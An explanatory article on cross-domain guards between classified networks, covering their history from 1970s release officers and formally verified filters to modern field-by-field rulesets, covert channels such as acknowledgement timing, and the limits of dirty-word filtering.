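# Cross-domain guards and automated release filters in classified networks

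## What a guard does and what it has to decide

A cross-domain guard is a device that connects two computer networks of different classification and inspects each item of data sent between them. It may pass the item, change it, hold it for a person to review, or block it. The main users are armed forces and intelligence agencies, which separate their networks by classification but still have to move some information between them. For instance, targeting data from a highly classified satellite has to reach combat units whose radios handle nothing above Secret.

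### Levels, compartments and domains

The United States sorts government information by the harm that its disclosure would do to national security. Landwehr (1981), in *A Survey of Formal Models for Computer Security*, lists the levels in rising order as unclassified, confidential, secret and top secret. A clearance is the government's finding, after an investigation, that it can trust a person with information up to a certain level. The holder must also have a "need to know", a job-related reason for seeing the particular document.

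Some subjects have their own formal compartment, which requires an extra clearance. Landwehr gives the example of a compartment for nuclear weapons, with markings such as "SECRET, NUCLEAR". Caveats are broader restrictions on sharing. Under the caveat "Originator Controlled" (ORCON), whoever produced the information must approve any further distribution. Other caveats depend on the reader's citizenship, so citizens of one allied country may be allowed to read a Secret document that citizens of another may not.

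Levels and compartments together form what mathematicians call a partial order. Write a marking as a pair (a, c), where a is the level and c the set of compartments. Then

(a, c) ≥ (b, d) if and only if a ≥ b and c ⊇ d,

and a person cleared to (a, c) may see information marked (b, d) only when this holds. Top Secret with NUCLEAR is above Secret with NUCLEAR. Secret with NUCLEAR and Top Secret with no compartment are not comparable at all, since one has the higher level and the other has the compartment. So it is a simplification to speak of "higher" and "lower" networks. Two networks can both be Secret and each still hold things that the other may not have.

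A security domain is a network or system that runs at one such marking, including any sharing restrictions, under one policy and one authority. Adam (2024), in *Fundamentals of Cross Domain Solutions (CDS)*, a US Defense Department briefing, gives the department's NIPRNet, SIPRNet and JWICS networks as examples. NIPRNet carries unclassified business, SIPRNet carries information up to Secret, and JWICS carries Top Secret intelligence. The briefing also lists the Secret networks that the United States shares with particular groups of allies, and the data bus inside a vehicle. When two domains are connected, the more highly classified one is the high side and the other is the low side. SIPRNet is therefore the high side of a link to NIPRNet and the low side of a link to JWICS.

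### Why data may go up but not down

Most thinking about computers that hold classified data goes back to a mathematical model that David Bell and Leonard LaPadula developed for the US Air Force in the early 1970s. Landwehr summarizes it as two rules. No user may read information above their clearance ("no read up"), and no user may lower the classification of information ("no write down").

The rule against writing down needs more explanation than the rule against reading up, because a person with a Top Secret clearance could presumably be trusted to write an unclassified note without putting secrets in it. Cryptosmith's *MLS Introduction*, a 2005 account of attempts to keep several levels apart on one computer, explains the rule by the Trojan horse, a program with a hidden function that its user would not have chosen to run. An attacker with only a Confidential clearance hides a macro in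 a word-processing file and asks a Top Secret user to look at the file. When she opens it, the macro runs with her permissions and, without her noticing, copies her Top Secret files into a folder that the attacker can read. The computer cannot distinguish the macro's writing from hers, so the rule has to stop both. If she opens the file in a session at the Confidential level instead, the macro can write to the attacker's folder, but the rule against reading up keeps it from reading her Top Secret files.

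Moving data to a higher network does not raise this secrecy concern. The users of a Top Secret network hold a higher clearance than a Secret report requires, though they still need the right compartments and a need to know to read it.

The drawback of the rule is that information accumulates at the highest classification level. A document written on a Top Secret system stays Top Secret even after its author has removed every sensitive line. With paper documents, an author and a security officer could agree that what remained was harmless and lower its classification. Landwehr uses the term "sanitization problem" for the question of when enough has been removed from a document. Downgrading is the broader term for moving information to a lower classification, whether or not anything had to be removed.

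Bell and LaPadula allowed for this by including "trusted subjects" in their model. These are programs that may write down because someone has judged that they will not leak secrets. Landwehr complained that the model offers little guidance on which programs deserve that trust. A guard that sends data from high to low is a trusted subject. Heckman, Schell and Reed point out in *A High-assurance, Virtual Guard Architecture* that the operating system's enforcement of the two rules, however good, does not ensure that a guard's releases are right, because the guard has permission to break one of them. The operating system can at least limit that permission. In their design, each guard has a highest level from which it may read and a lowest level to which it may write, so a guard set up for Secret to Unclassified cannot access Top Secret data even if its own software is faulty.

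The original hope was that people with different clearances could share a single computer. Such machines proved expensive and hard to verify, while ordinary computers became cheap, so most military organisations built a separate network for each classification level. This removed most of the sharing inside the machine but moved the problem to the points where the networks meet. Cryptosmith points out that a guard there concentrates the protection in one device, which is bound to interest attackers.

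### Guards, other cross-domain solutions, firewalls and diodes

"Cross-domain solution" is the official term for any approved system that lets people reach, or move data between, different security domains. Adam divides them into three types:

- An access solution lets a person on a high-side computer work with a low-side system without moving files between the two. Keystrokes and mouse movements go down, and a picture of the screen comes back up. This type has the most units in use.
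- A transfer solution moves data from one domain to another, in one direction or both, and filters it on the way.
- A multilevel solution stores data of several classifications in one place and shows each user only what his or her clearance allows. It usually works together with a transfer solution, which changes the label when an item has to move.

The security manual of New Zealand's signals intelligence agency, the GCSB, sorts its "gateways" under the same three names. A guard is a transfer solution. Access solutions may account for more units, but most of the different products are transfer solutions. Heckman and colleagues counted 19 transfer devices among the 28 entries on the US government's list of deployable solutions in January 2012.

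A guard sits between networks and refuses some traffic, as a firewall does, so people new to guards tend to mistake them for strong firewalls. In Adam's comparison, a firewall normally joins networks of the same level, where most connections are allowed, and blocks some of them. A guard joins networks of different levels, where all connections are blocked by default, and allows a few. A firewall works mainly on packets, the small units into which networks cut their traffic, and most firewalls forward packets that satisfy the rules. A guard extracts the whole message or file from the traffic, examines the content, and starts a new transmission on the other side without forwarding any of the original packets. It can also change an item's classification, which a firewall never does. Commercial testing is enough for a firewall, but a guard needs government-run testing and authorisation, since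 about 2018 under the National Security Agency requirements called Raise the Bar.

A data diode is much simpler than a guard. Cryptosmith describes the usual construction as a fibre-optic link with only a transmitter at one end and only a receiver at the other, so data can travel only one way. No software error can reverse it. However, the sender gets no confirmation that data arrived and has no efficient way of slowing down when the receiver is overloaded. A diode also controls only the direction of flow. An upward diode prevents any leak through that link but can still carry a virus to the high side, and a downward diode carries whatever the high side puts into it, secret or not. Designers therefore often put diodes inside or around a guard to fix the direction of each flow, and rely on the guard's filters to check the content.

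### What can go wrong in each direction

When data moves from a lower classification level to a higher one, the main danger is malicious content. The Bell-LaPadula rules do not stop it, because they permit upward flow. Cryptosmith describes a 1984 demonstration in which the computer scientist Fred Cohen released a virus at the unclassified level of a system that obeyed the rules, and it spread quickly to every higher level. A guard on an upward path therefore checks for harmful code and for malformed data that could disrupt the software that opens it.

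When data moves from high to low, the danger is disclosure, which has three sources that need rather different defences. The first is an honest mistake, such as when an officer attaches the wrong file, or deletes a classified paragraph without knowing that the word processor has kept the text hidden in the document. The second is a dishonest user who has a clearance and a legitimate account and wants to leak information. The third is hostile software on the high side, which needs no human accomplice and can hide data inside an ordinary-looking picture, where no reviewer will see it.

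A list of forbidden words may well catch classified text that an officer includes by mistake. It will do little against a spy who knows roughly what is on the list and avoids it, and nothing against software that encodes its message in the colours of a photograph. A guard's success against accidental spills is therefore weak evidence that it would stop deliberate ones. Imports and releases are also connected, since an outside attacker can send hostile software up to the classified network and then use it to send data down. A guard that is strict about releases but lax about imports is vulnerable to this attack.

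### One message from high to low

The guard is only one part of the release path, the series of human and automatic steps between the high side and the low side. Official thinking has been moving towards this wider view. *Cross domain approach and architecture* (2026), guidance from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), treats cross-domain work as a way of understanding and reducing the risks in an organisation's data flows, and rejects the idea that a single appliance between two networks removes the risk.

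Suppose a logistics officer on SIPRNet has to tell a port, through an unclassified network, when a supply ship will arrive. She writes the message, reads it over and adds a security label, a machine-readable mark that gives its classification as Unclassified. She then signs it digitally, which ties the message to her and makes any later alteration detectable.

The Standard Mail Guard, a 1990s device for e-mail between networks of different security levels, illustrates well the checks a guard can run on a message. According to Cryptosmith, it verified the signature, looked up the signer in a list of people allowed to send mail through it, and searched the text for words associated with classified information. It let an attachment through only if the sender had reviewed the file and sealed it with a special program.

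Some rulesets, the configured checks for a particular flow of data, then send the message to a human reviewer, who releases or rejects it. They may do this for every message or only when a check flags a possible problem. Cryptosmith warns against relying too heavily on this step, citing accounts from military security officers of reviewers who end up approving everything unread, partly from boredom and partly to keep the traffic moving.

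If the message passes, the guard delivers it to the low side. Heckman and colleagues divide the guard into input, release and output stages, and let only the release stage lower a classification. Each stage passes its result to the next through a buffer that outside programs cannot alter, so a message cannot bypass the checks. Finally, the guard logs who sent what, which checks ran and with what results, and who approved the release.

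A guard can make two kinds of error. A false release occurs when it passes an item it should have stopped, such as the officer's attachment if it still contains the ship's classified later stops in text she thought she had deleted. A false block occurs when the guard stops an item that could have gone through. For example, it might refuse a clean message because the ship's name happens to match a codeword on the list.

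A wrongly blocked message is easier to notice and fix than a false release, because the officer who sent it will complain within the hour. A false release looks the same in the log as a correct one, and no one can reliably recall the information. Cryptosmith notes that a defence organisation may not learn of such a weakness until after a diplomatic or military disaster. Any count of known false releases is therefore a minimum.

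False blocks matter too. During the 1991 Gulf War, satellite images were valuable for planning attacks but did not arrive as fast as the forces could have used them. People who cannot get their work through a guard may also carry it across on a disc or memory stick, and Adam lists fewer spills from removable media among the reasons for having a cross-domain solution. A guard that blocked everything would make no false releases, so a figure for either error means little without the other.

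How much of the decision a machine can make depends heavily on the kind of data. In 1981, Landwehr expected automatic methods for cleaning highly formatted information to exist within a few years, but doubted that a completely general program was feasible. This proved about right, and since the 1980s guards have checked formatted military records field by field and released them without a reviewer. Free text is harder because its sensitivity can depend on its meaning or on what it is combined with. Landwehr imagines a photograph of the Statue of Liberty and the caption "Location of secret Particle Beam Weapon", which could each be unclassified alone but might be top secret together. A guard that judges one message at a time would miss the connection if the photograph and caption came separately. Heckman and colleagues say downgrading so often requires human review because algorithms are unreliable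 at recognising sensitive content.

A language model might be a candidate for this part of the work. It is a program that has been trained on a very large body of text to estimate which word, or piece of a word, is likely to come next. It writes an answer, including a verdict such as "release" or "hold", by repeating that step. Many systems pick each piece partly at random from the likely ones, so the same document can get a different verdict on a second run. Even with the randomness switched off, a small change in the wording of the document or the instructions can change the result.

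## The first guards, 1970s to early 1990s: human release officers and proved software

The engineers who designed the first guards, in the late 1970s, expected a person, not software, to judge whether a text was safe to release. The software only had to ensure that nothing reached the low side without that person's approval. Some of the engineers then tried to prove mathematically that it did this.

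The need for guards arose because the Department of Defense, with few exceptions, could not rely on its computers to keep users out of each other's data. It therefore cleared every user of a system to the same level, as Gerald Dinneen, an assistant secretary of defense, explained in his keynote address in the department's *Proceedings of the Seminar on the DoD Computer Security Initiative Program* (1979). Dinneen imagined a message system with 25 sources and 200 recipients, in which five sources withhold their information because ten recipients lack the clearance or the need to know. He wanted to build such a system on a computer that the department could trust to enforce the rules. The alternatives were to clear the ten recipients to a level they did not need, run duplicate systems, or deny people data that their jobs required.

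In 1980 Stephen Walker, who chaired the department's computer security consortium, set out what such a computer would need. Government teams had broken into every commercial system they tried. Walker argued in *The advent of trusted computer operating systems* that closing the holes they found was not enough, because failing to find more flaws does not prove that none remain. The alternative was a security kernel, a small core of the operating system that makes all access decisions. The kernel has to check every access by every program, be protected from alteration by other software, and do exactly what its designers intended. Because the kernel is small, there is some hope of proving this. The department was paying for one such system, the Kernelized Secure Operating System (KSOS), which was to look like UNIX to its users. The first application Walker listed for it was a guard.

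### The ACCAT Guard and its release officer

The ACCAT Guard connected two databases, or two networks, that ran at different classification levels. It took its name from a Navy testbed, the Advanced Command and Control Architectural Testbed. Landwehr (1981), in *Best Available Technologies (BATs) for Computer Security*, lists the Navy and the Pentagon's research agency ARPA as its sponsors and Logicon as its builder.

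Walker describes how a guard of this design handles a query. A user of the low database sends the query, and the guard passes it to the high database. The reply might contain information classified at the higher level, so an operator at the guard, or a program running on it, removes anything that may not go to the low side. The security kernel then shows the edited reply to a "Security Watch Officer", who decides its new classification. If that classification is no higher than the low system may hold, the guard forwards the reply. Otherwise the reply goes back for more editing.

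The kernel itself shows the officer the text, because an ordinary program could contain a Trojan horse that displays a harmless reply and sends a different one. If the kernel is sound, the officer can at least be confident that the text on the screen is the text that will be sent.

The proofs behind the ACCAT Guard covered less than planned. Its builders specified the downgrading program in Gypsy, a University of Texas language in which a programmer writes both a program and a mathematical statement of what it must do. But in late 1981 Landwehr still listed verification as a plan, and only for some of the software. KSOS was far too slow when ordinary UNIX programs ran on top of its kernel, and its development contract ended in December 1980. The prototype guard ran on unmodified UNIX, without the KSOS kernel, while the Navy paid Logicon to find out whether the guard could run directly on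 that kernel.

The verification of the kernel's top-level specification apparently succeeded. It showed that the specified operations obeyed the Bell-LaPadula rules, including the rule against writing down. The engineers checked by hand that a few samples of the actual code matched the specification. But the guard's downgrading program, as a trusted subject, was exempt from the rule against writing down. The theorem could therefore help to show that no other program sent data down, while the watch officer chose which replies to release.

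Landwehr reports discouraging evidence about how much care to expect from release officers. The Navy and ARPA tried out a message system, SIGMA, at the headquarters of the US Pacific commander. It asked users to confirm any action that could cause an insecure flow of information, and most confirmed every operation without understanding it or thinking about it. These users were approving their own work in the middle of other tasks, so an officer with no other duty might well do better. Still, the evidence suggests that requiring confirmation does not by itself make people judge what they are confirming.

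### Smaller guards, and guards without an operator

The LSI Guard was meant to do the same work with much less software. I. P. Sharp Associates began it for the Navy in 1980, on the LSI-11, a small computer from Digital Equipment. The guard program ran directly on the hardware, without UNIX or a kernel, and supported one operator, while the ACCAT Guard could support several. It was written in Euclid, a language designed to make proofs about programs easier. Landwehr lists a formal specification for the LSI Guard but no verification, so in 1981 nothing had been proved about it. He also thought a conventional language with a reliable compiler, used with discipline, was a better choice than a "verifiable" language whose compiler few people had tested.

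Logicon meanwhile adapted the ACCAT design for the Army's Forces Command. The FORSCOM Guard sat between several terminals and one host computer of the worldwide military command and control system, and a single operator screened the traffic for all the terminals. To make that workload possible, the programmers built in a good deal of knowledge about what users were likely to be doing on the host, so the guard could filter more accurately. It ran on standard UNIX because KSOS was not available. The Army found it fast enough for a trial, though some users complained.

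Two more guards being designed in 1981, one for planning NASA's shuttle flights and one for a Korean air intelligence system, were meant to work without an operator. The MITRE Corporation, a non-profit that did engineering work for the government, planned for the guard to track the user's last command. A program can check the response to an editing command because it follows a standard form, but a database query may return significant information. The designers could therefore do without a human reviewer only as far as they could predict what a legitimate reply would look like.

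### What the University of Texas proved

Donald Good's group at the University of Texas, which developed Gypsy, went further than anyone else in proving a guard correct. Their Message Flow Modulator was meant to filter messages leaving the Navy's Ocean Surveillance Information System. *Mechanical Proofs about Computer Programs* (Good, 1984) explains that the modulator checks each message against a list of forbidden patterns. Each pattern is a sequence of letters and digits, and it can allow for punctuation or spaces between them, so it can still catch a codeword with a hyphen in the middle. If a phrase in a message matches a pattern, the modulator rejects the message and writes both the message and the pattern to an audit log. It forwards all other messages with a very minor change.

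The theorem has a simple form. Let *x* be the stream of characters that arrives, *r* the list of patterns, *y* the stream that leaves for the destination, and *z* the audit log. Then for every possible *x*,

y = f(x, r) and z = g(x, r),

where *f* and *g* are exact mathematical definitions of the two outputs. This is a strong kind of specification, because it fixes every character that leaves the device. It covers badly formed input as well, such as a message that runs past the limit of 7,200 characters.

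Good explains the proof on a simplified version of the modulator. Suppose that pass(*m*) is whatever the device should send on for a single message *m*: the message itself if it is acceptable, and nothing if it is not. The correct output *P* for a whole sequence of messages then follows from two rules:

- P(no messages) = nothing
- P(s followed by m) = P(s) followed by pass(m)

The program reads the input in a loop, one message at a time. Let *p* be the number of characters it has read. The proof shows by induction that, at the start of each turn of the loop, the output equals *P* of the messages contained in the first *p* characters. This is true at first, when *p* is zero and there is no output. If it is true before a turn, it is true afterward, because the turn reads one more message *m* and adds pass(*m*) to the output. When *p* reaches the end of the input, the statement applies to the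 whole input and is the theorem. The loop must also stop, since *p* grows on every turn and cannot exceed the length of the input. The Gypsy software generated the formulas for everything except the argument that the loop stops, and either proved them automatically or checked a proof that a person guided.

The induction never uses the definition of pass(*m*), and Good proved this level of the design while the test for unacceptable messages was still undefined. This helps the engineer, who can establish the overall structure first and fill in the details later. It also means this part of the proof holds whether the test is sensible or useless.

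The finished modulator filled the blank, and the group proved that its code finds every phrase that matches a pattern. But the list *r* remained an input. If the list contains a ship's codeword, the theorem guarantees that no message with that codeword in a matching form will get through. It also guarantees that the modulator will forward an officer's message saying "the tanker we discussed leaves on Tuesday" if no pattern matches. The proof does not cover whether that sentence gives away a secret.

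The modulator was small but took 13 months of one person's work, or just under two executable lines per working day. It had 556 lines of executable code and 1,283 lines of specification, and the proof consisted of 304 conditions plus 44 supporting lemmas, four of which the group assumed without proof. The modulator passed every test that an outside group devised for it, in a live operational setting, on the first attempt and without modification.

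In *General Message Flow Modulator*, Siebert and Good (1984) then separated the mechanism from the filter. They proved a design for a family of guards that leaves the filters, message format and log contents open. An operator selects one of several built-in filters and one of several transformations, such as encryption or a change of security level. The operator can also switch to manual mode and pass, edit or reject each message, much as with the LSI Guard. The theorem states that the guard applies the selected filter and transformation to every message and sends out only the results, in the order the messages arrived. The proof consists of 89 formulas and rests on two assumptions about the ordering of timestamps.

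Siebert and Good's demonstration program offered five filters. Two used lists of patterns, one checked the format, one rejected everything, and one passed everything. If an operator selects the filter that passes everything and leaves the messages untransformed, the guard sends every message between the two networks unchanged. The theorem about the design still holds. In manual mode, it guarantees only that the machine carries out the operator's decision, whatever that is. Siebert and Good define "unauthorized material" as any output other than the output in the specification, so a secret that the filter lets through counts as authorised. They acknowledge that completing the proof for a particular guard would require specifying and proving its filter too.

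None of these results established, or was said to establish, that a given text was harmless. They were still useful, because a proof of this kind rules out faults that an attacker would look for: a message that bypasses the filter, an overlong message that puts the program in an unplanned state, and an output that differs from what the filter approved. Even a fallible list of patterns has some use against honest mistakes, which were probably the more common problem. In the Department of Defense's *Proceedings of the Fourth Seminar on the DoD Computer Security Initiative* (1981), James Burrows of the National Bureau of Standards cited estimates that errors, omissions and modifications of data caused trouble ten times as often as intentional disclosures.

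Walker ranked the ways a trusted computer could fail. He rated the specification and the program code as high risks and the choice of security policy as only a moderate one, because people can readily understand and review a policy. This is reasonable for a shared computer, where the policy compares a user's clearance with a file's label. For a guard that handles free text, the policy would have to define which sentences are secret, and nobody could write that definition. The Texas group reduced the risks Walker rated highest, but the remaining policy risk is much larger in a guard than in the systems he had in mind.

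Landwehr found in his survey that verification in general had exposed only a few security flaws. He thought its main benefit was making designers think hard about their work. According to *Gypsy and the GVE* (1999), a set of slides on the Texas tools, the group redid the research version of the modulator as a fully verified product, but no one ever deployed it.

### The confinement problem and the acknowledgement

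A guard that inspects every message can still leak data by other means. In 1973 Butler Lampson described the general difficulty as the confinement problem, which is how to let a program work on private data and be sure that it will not pass the data to anyone else. Even a program that cannot write files or send mail can leak data through a covert channel, which is any effect on its surroundings that an outsider can observe and that the two have agreed to use as a signal.

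In Walker's example, a program with access to secrets signals by taking up more or less of a shared disk, and a program without access reads the message from the number of free pages. He believed that a security kernel could eliminate unauthorised *direct* access, since it checks every request. Covert channels were harder to eliminate. Some were easy to remove, others impossible (switching off the power is always a signal), and removing them often slowed the system down. So the practical question was how fast a channel could run before it mattered. One organisation had decided it could accept channels at about the speed of a teletype, which it hoped to control by physical measures, but not at the speed of a line printer. This was quite a generous limit, since a teletype of the period printed about ten characters a second, or more than 800,000 a day.

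The acknowledgement is the most persistent example at a network boundary. When a low network sends reports up to a high one, a data diode would stop any leak downwards, but the sender would get no confirmation. The obvious remedy is for the high side to return a short, fixed acknowledgement for each report. Its content is always the same, so a filter would have nothing to block.

A hostile program on the high side could leak data through the timing of its replies, even if their contents carry no information. It could answer after 10 milliseconds to signal a 0 and after 20 milliseconds to signal a 1. With equal numbers of each, a reply takes 15 milliseconds on average, so the program can send about 67 bits a second. That is roughly eight characters a second, close to the speed of a teletype.

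In 1993, Myong Kang and Ira Moskowitz of the Naval Research Laboratory published an answer that became known as the NRL Pump. The pump sits between the two networks and holds messages in transit in a buffer. When the low side sends a message, the pump stores it and sends the acknowledgement itself. It then delivers the message to the high side and waits for the high side's reply, which it does not forward to the low side.

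This would solve the problem if the buffer were unlimited, because only the pump's behaviour would be visible to the low side. But a real buffer can fill up. If the hostile program stops accepting messages until the buffer is full, the pump has to make the low side wait for a free space. The program can then signal to the low side as before, by choosing when to free each space.

Kang and Moskowitz therefore made the pump delay each acknowledgement by a random time, whose average follows the average of the high side's recent response times. When the high side is slow, the acknowledgements slow down too, so the low side sends less and the buffer rarely fills. A single acknowledgement reveals very little about any single reply. If the pump averages the last 30 response times, a hostile program that delays one reply by 10 milliseconds moves the average by only a third of a millisecond, and the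 random variation hides the change. To get a signal through, the program has to change its pace over many messages, which makes the channel far slower. The pump keeps delivery reliable but still leaks a little, because the low side cannot adapt to the high side's speed without receiving some information about it.

This solution suits traffic that goes up. When a guard releases text downwards, hostile software does not need to use timing, because the released text is a much better channel. If each of twenty sentences has two equally natural wordings, the choices together carry twenty bits. No list of patterns would stop such a message, and a careful officer would approve it.

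### LOCK and the Standard Mail Guard

The Standard Mail Guard brought the high-assurance approach into everyday use. Its developers built it on LOCK, an operating system designed to enforce restrictions regardless of what users or even administrators do. Cryptosmith describes this kind of reliability as the aim of all multilevel systems.

LOCK's main contribution to guards was a mechanism called type enforcement. The system assigns every program to a domain and every file to a type, and a fixed table sets which domains may read or write which types. A designer can use the table to force mail through a sequence of steps. The program that receives mail from the network may write only files of the type "unchecked". Only the checking program may read unchecked files or write files of the type "approved", and the program that sends mail out may read only approved files. A fault in the complicated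 network software then cannot let a message bypass the checks. The Texas theorem gave a similar assurance, but for only one program. With type enforcement the operating system imposes the sequence, so an administrator can replace the checking program without redoing the argument that nothing bypasses it, although the new program may check messages less well than the old one.

*mls tools*, a product announcement from May 1995, lists the Standard Mail Guard as installed, accredited and operating at a number of Defense Department sites. The guard automatically passed mail in both directions between two networks, provided the mail was classified no higher than the lower network. It relied only on the sender's signature and its own automatic checks, whereas the ACCAT Guard had a watch officer read each item. Judgement about content thus moved from an independent reader to the author, who knows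 the subject better but is also the person most likely to have made a mistake or to be a spy.

Later guards mostly kept the automation but dropped the high-assurance systems beneath it. Heckman and colleagues argued in 2012 that most guards ran on low-assurance operating systems that an attacker could subvert, and that this limited how far apart in classification the connected networks could safely be. They work for a company that sells high-assurance systems, so they had a commercial interest in making this argument. But the security kernel was meant to remove the same risk, because an attacker who controls the system underneath a guard can defeat even a good filter.

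## Filters from the 1990s onward: labels, dirty words and format checks

Once guards began releasing most items without a watch officer, the decision depended mainly on their filters. These simple programs compare each item with preset formats, values and words, and hold or reject any item that fails.

Two American guards from this period became widely used. Lockheed Martin (2015) dates its development of Radiant Mercury, a guard for the US Navy, to 1992. The U.S. Navy's *Exhibit R-2, RDT&E Budget Item Justification* (2012) mentions more than 420 sites and 660 fielded systems. The other guard is the Air Force's Information Support Server Environment (ISSE). *Cross-domain Transfer* (Gwin and Barrett, 2016), an article published by the Defense Department information centre CSIAC, says ISSE began in 1988 as a guard for a single kind of message, threat updates for the US Air Forces in Europe,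 and took its present name when it was certified in 1995. Gwin and Barrett counted 734 "threads", which are one-way data paths with their own rulesets, on 73 ISSE systems in September 2015.

### Checking a message field by field

Two Canadian defence researchers, Brown and Charlebois, point out in *Security classification using automated learning (SCALE)* (2010) that Radiant Mercury and ISSE work best on highly structured data. A structured message has a fixed set of fields, each with a known meaning. The guard parses the message, splitting it into those fields according to an exact specification, and then applies a rule to each field.

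Many of the rules are format checks. GCSB's *Content Filtering*, a chapter of the New Zealand manual, gives examples: a numeric field may contain only numbers, other fields may use only a defined set of characters, and every field must stay within a set length. The guard blocks anything the rules do not expressly permit. Other rules address sensitivity and may require the guard to delete a field or make it less precise.

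Suppose that a Secret network tracks merchant ships, and a coastguard on an unclassified network needs to know where they are. The positions are harmless in themselves, but the name of the sensor that found the ships is secret, and so is its accuracy. An invented report might pass through the ruleset like this:

| Field | High side | Rule | Low side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label | SECRET | Must be SECRET; change to UNCLASSIFIED if every other rule succeeds | UNCLASSIFIED |
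| Time | 14 MAR 0642Z | Must be a valid time, no later than the guard's clock | 14 MAR 0642Z |
| Ship | CORAL TRADER | Must be on the list of merchant ships | CORAL TRADER |
| Position | 36.4172N 014.8836E | Must be a valid position; round to one decimal place | 36.4N 014.9E |
| Speed | 12 | Must be a whole number from 0 to 40 | 12 |
| Sensor | RADAR 7B | Remove | (none) |

The guard sends a new message built from the last column. The rounded latitude can be wrong by up to three nautical miles, which hides the sensor's accuracy but is still good enough for the coastguard. If the speed field had contained "12, see note", the report would have failed the whole-number rule. Brown and Charlebois say Radiant Mercury and ISSE generally quarantine such data until a human operator has looked at it.

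Radiant Mercury has done a very similar job in practice, according to a leaked internal NSA newsletter from March 2006, which The Intercept published as *Info on Ships Is Now Available to the SECRET-Level Warfighter* (2018). Large merchant ships broadcast their identity, position, course and speed by radio. The NSA collected these signals, but most military users lacked the clearance for its records, which could contain clues to how the agency gathers intelligence. The agency was receiving 1.2 million records a day, far too many for analysts to clean by hand. Radiant Mercury removed the revealing content and sent the rest to the Navy and Coast Guard at the Secret level, almost in real time.

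People still make the release decision in a system like this, but they make it when they write the ruleset. Somebody has to judge that the sensor's name is sensitive and that a position to the nearest tenth of a degree is not. The guard then applies that judgement identically to every report, which makes it more consistent than a tired reviewer but also means that it repeats any mistake in the ruleset. If the NSA's ruleset had overlooked one revealing field, the guard could have released that field more than a million times if nobody had noticed for a day.

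Even correct rules can fail across a series of messages. Suppose the Coral Trader is heading due north at 12 knots and the guard releases a report every minute. The rounded latitude stays at 36.4 for up to half an hour and then changes to 36.5. When it changes, anyone on the low side knows the ship has just crossed 36.45 degrees. The ship travels only a fifth of a nautical mile in a minute, so they now know its latitude to within about that distance, much more precisely than the author of the rounding rule intended.

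A guard would have to remember earlier reports to catch this, and some designers deliberately avoid that. The British software company Isode says in *M-Guard*, a description of its own guard, that each check depends only on the current message. This makes the guard simpler and lets several copies share the traffic. A ruleset author who anticipates the problem can still reduce it by releasing reports less often.

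Free text is much harder to handle. Suppose the position report also has a remarks field of up to 200 characters. The guard can check the length and the alphabet, but 200 characters can easily hold a secret. The ruleset's author can consider all 41 permitted values of the speed field in advance, but not the roughly 10^286 remarks that are possible with 26 letters and a space. The author can delete the field, send every report with a remark to a reviewer, or search the remarks for forbidden words.

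### Schemas, and what they leave open

XML is a common format for structured data, in which a pair of tags names each value. An XML schema formally describes the tags a document may contain, their order, and the values allowed between them. Software can check a document against a schema, so the schema can replace much of the specialised code that a guard would otherwise need for each format. The Data Sync Guard, made by the defence company BAE, accepts a document only if it fits one of the guard's supported schemas.

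The quality of this check depends on the schema. In 2011 guidance on writing schemas for cross-domain use, the NSA warned that a poorly written schema can undermine even the best-designed guard. It also noted that a schema for data crossing between domains may have to be stricter than one for the same data inside a domain. Schemas written for ordinary use tend to be permissive so that different programs can work together. If such a schema allows an optional comment of any length, a document with a classified paragraph in the comment passes the check.

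An ordinary schema may not express rules about the relation between fields well. For such rules, the NSA published guidance in 2012 on Schematron, a language for stating conditions on the content of an XML document. For instance, a Schematron rule could require that a report on a warship contain no destination.

XML also allows several ways of writing the same content, for example with different spacing. Hostile software could use these differences as a covert channel, writing one space for a 0 and two for a 1. To prevent this, Isode has the sending program put each message into a single standard form. M-Guard then applies the same conversion and rejects the message if any byte changes, since a change means the sender did not use the standard form. This closes the channel in the layout, but hostile software can still signal through the values, for example by reporting a ship's speed of about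 12.5 knots as either 12 or 13.

M-Guard accepts or rejects messages but never changes them, so a program on the high side has to remove the sensor's name and round the position before the message arrives. Radiant Mercury makes those changes in the guard itself. Isode argues that M-Guard's approach makes the guard smaller and therefore more secure. That seems right, but the rules must then be strict enough to catch a faulty sanitising program. In the example above, M-Guard's rules would have to reject any report with a sensor field or a second decimal place.

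In later guidance on JSON, another text format for structured data, the NSA said that schema validation alone will not prevent unauthorised transfers. It told users to add other filters, including virus checks and a search for dirty words.

### Labels and dirty words

For documents written by people, the guard usually checks the security label first. It compares the classification and any sharing restrictions with what the destination may hold, and stops the document if the label is missing or too high. Isode's *Boundary Guards* describes built-in support for NATO's standard label format, which lets a guard read labels from different allies' systems in the same way.

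The Data Sync Guard also looks for labels that users typed into the text. If someone labels a document Unclassified but leaves a paragraph marked "(S)" for Secret, the guard can detect the contradiction. Guards need character recognition to read markings inside pictures, and in 2018 the NSA published a study of how they could use it to decide whether an image may cross.

A label check is only as reliable as the person or program that chose the label, and a digital signature does not show that the label was right. Brown and Charlebois cite testimony to the US Congress that about half of military-related government documents are overclassified, and a guard that follows the labels will block many of those needlessly. Underclassified documents are more dangerous, because the label check lets them through. Guards search the text for dirty words largely to catch these documents.

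In a typical search, the guard extracts the text and converts it to a standard form, such as all capitals. It compares the text with the dirty-word list, which may contain codewords, project names and classification markings. The list can also contain patterns, such as two digits, a point, four more digits and an N or S, which would match a precise latitude. The guard then ignores any match that is on a list of clean words. These are typically harmless expressions that contain a dirty word, such as "secretary", which contains "secret". If any match remains, the guard blocks the document or holds it for review.

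Suppose that LARK is the codeword for a submarine patrol. The list will catch an officer who forgets to delete the codeword from an unclassified e-mail, which is probably the most common kind of mistake. It has much more trouble with the following:

- **Synonyms.** "The boat up north" means the same thing to anyone who knows about the patrol, and does not match.
- **Misspellings.** "LRAK" does not match either. The guard could accept near misses, but with one wrong letter allowed, LARK also matches "park", "dark", "mark" and "lard".
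- **Lookalike characters.** The Cyrillic letter А looks like a Latin A but has a different number in Unicode, the standard that assigns a number to every character. A codeword with the Cyrillic letter looks normal on the screen and does not match the list.
- **Context.** An e-mail about birds on the base contains the codeword and gives nothing away.
- **Combination.** One message orders cold-weather clothing for 130 people, another frees a berth from 3 March, and a third cancels the crew's leave. Together they may reveal the patrol, though each is harmless and contains no dirty word.

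Better text processing can help with the misspellings and lookalike characters. For instance, a guard can reject any character outside the expected alphabet. But whether a synonym or a combination is sensitive depends on facts about the world that adding more words to the list will not supply.

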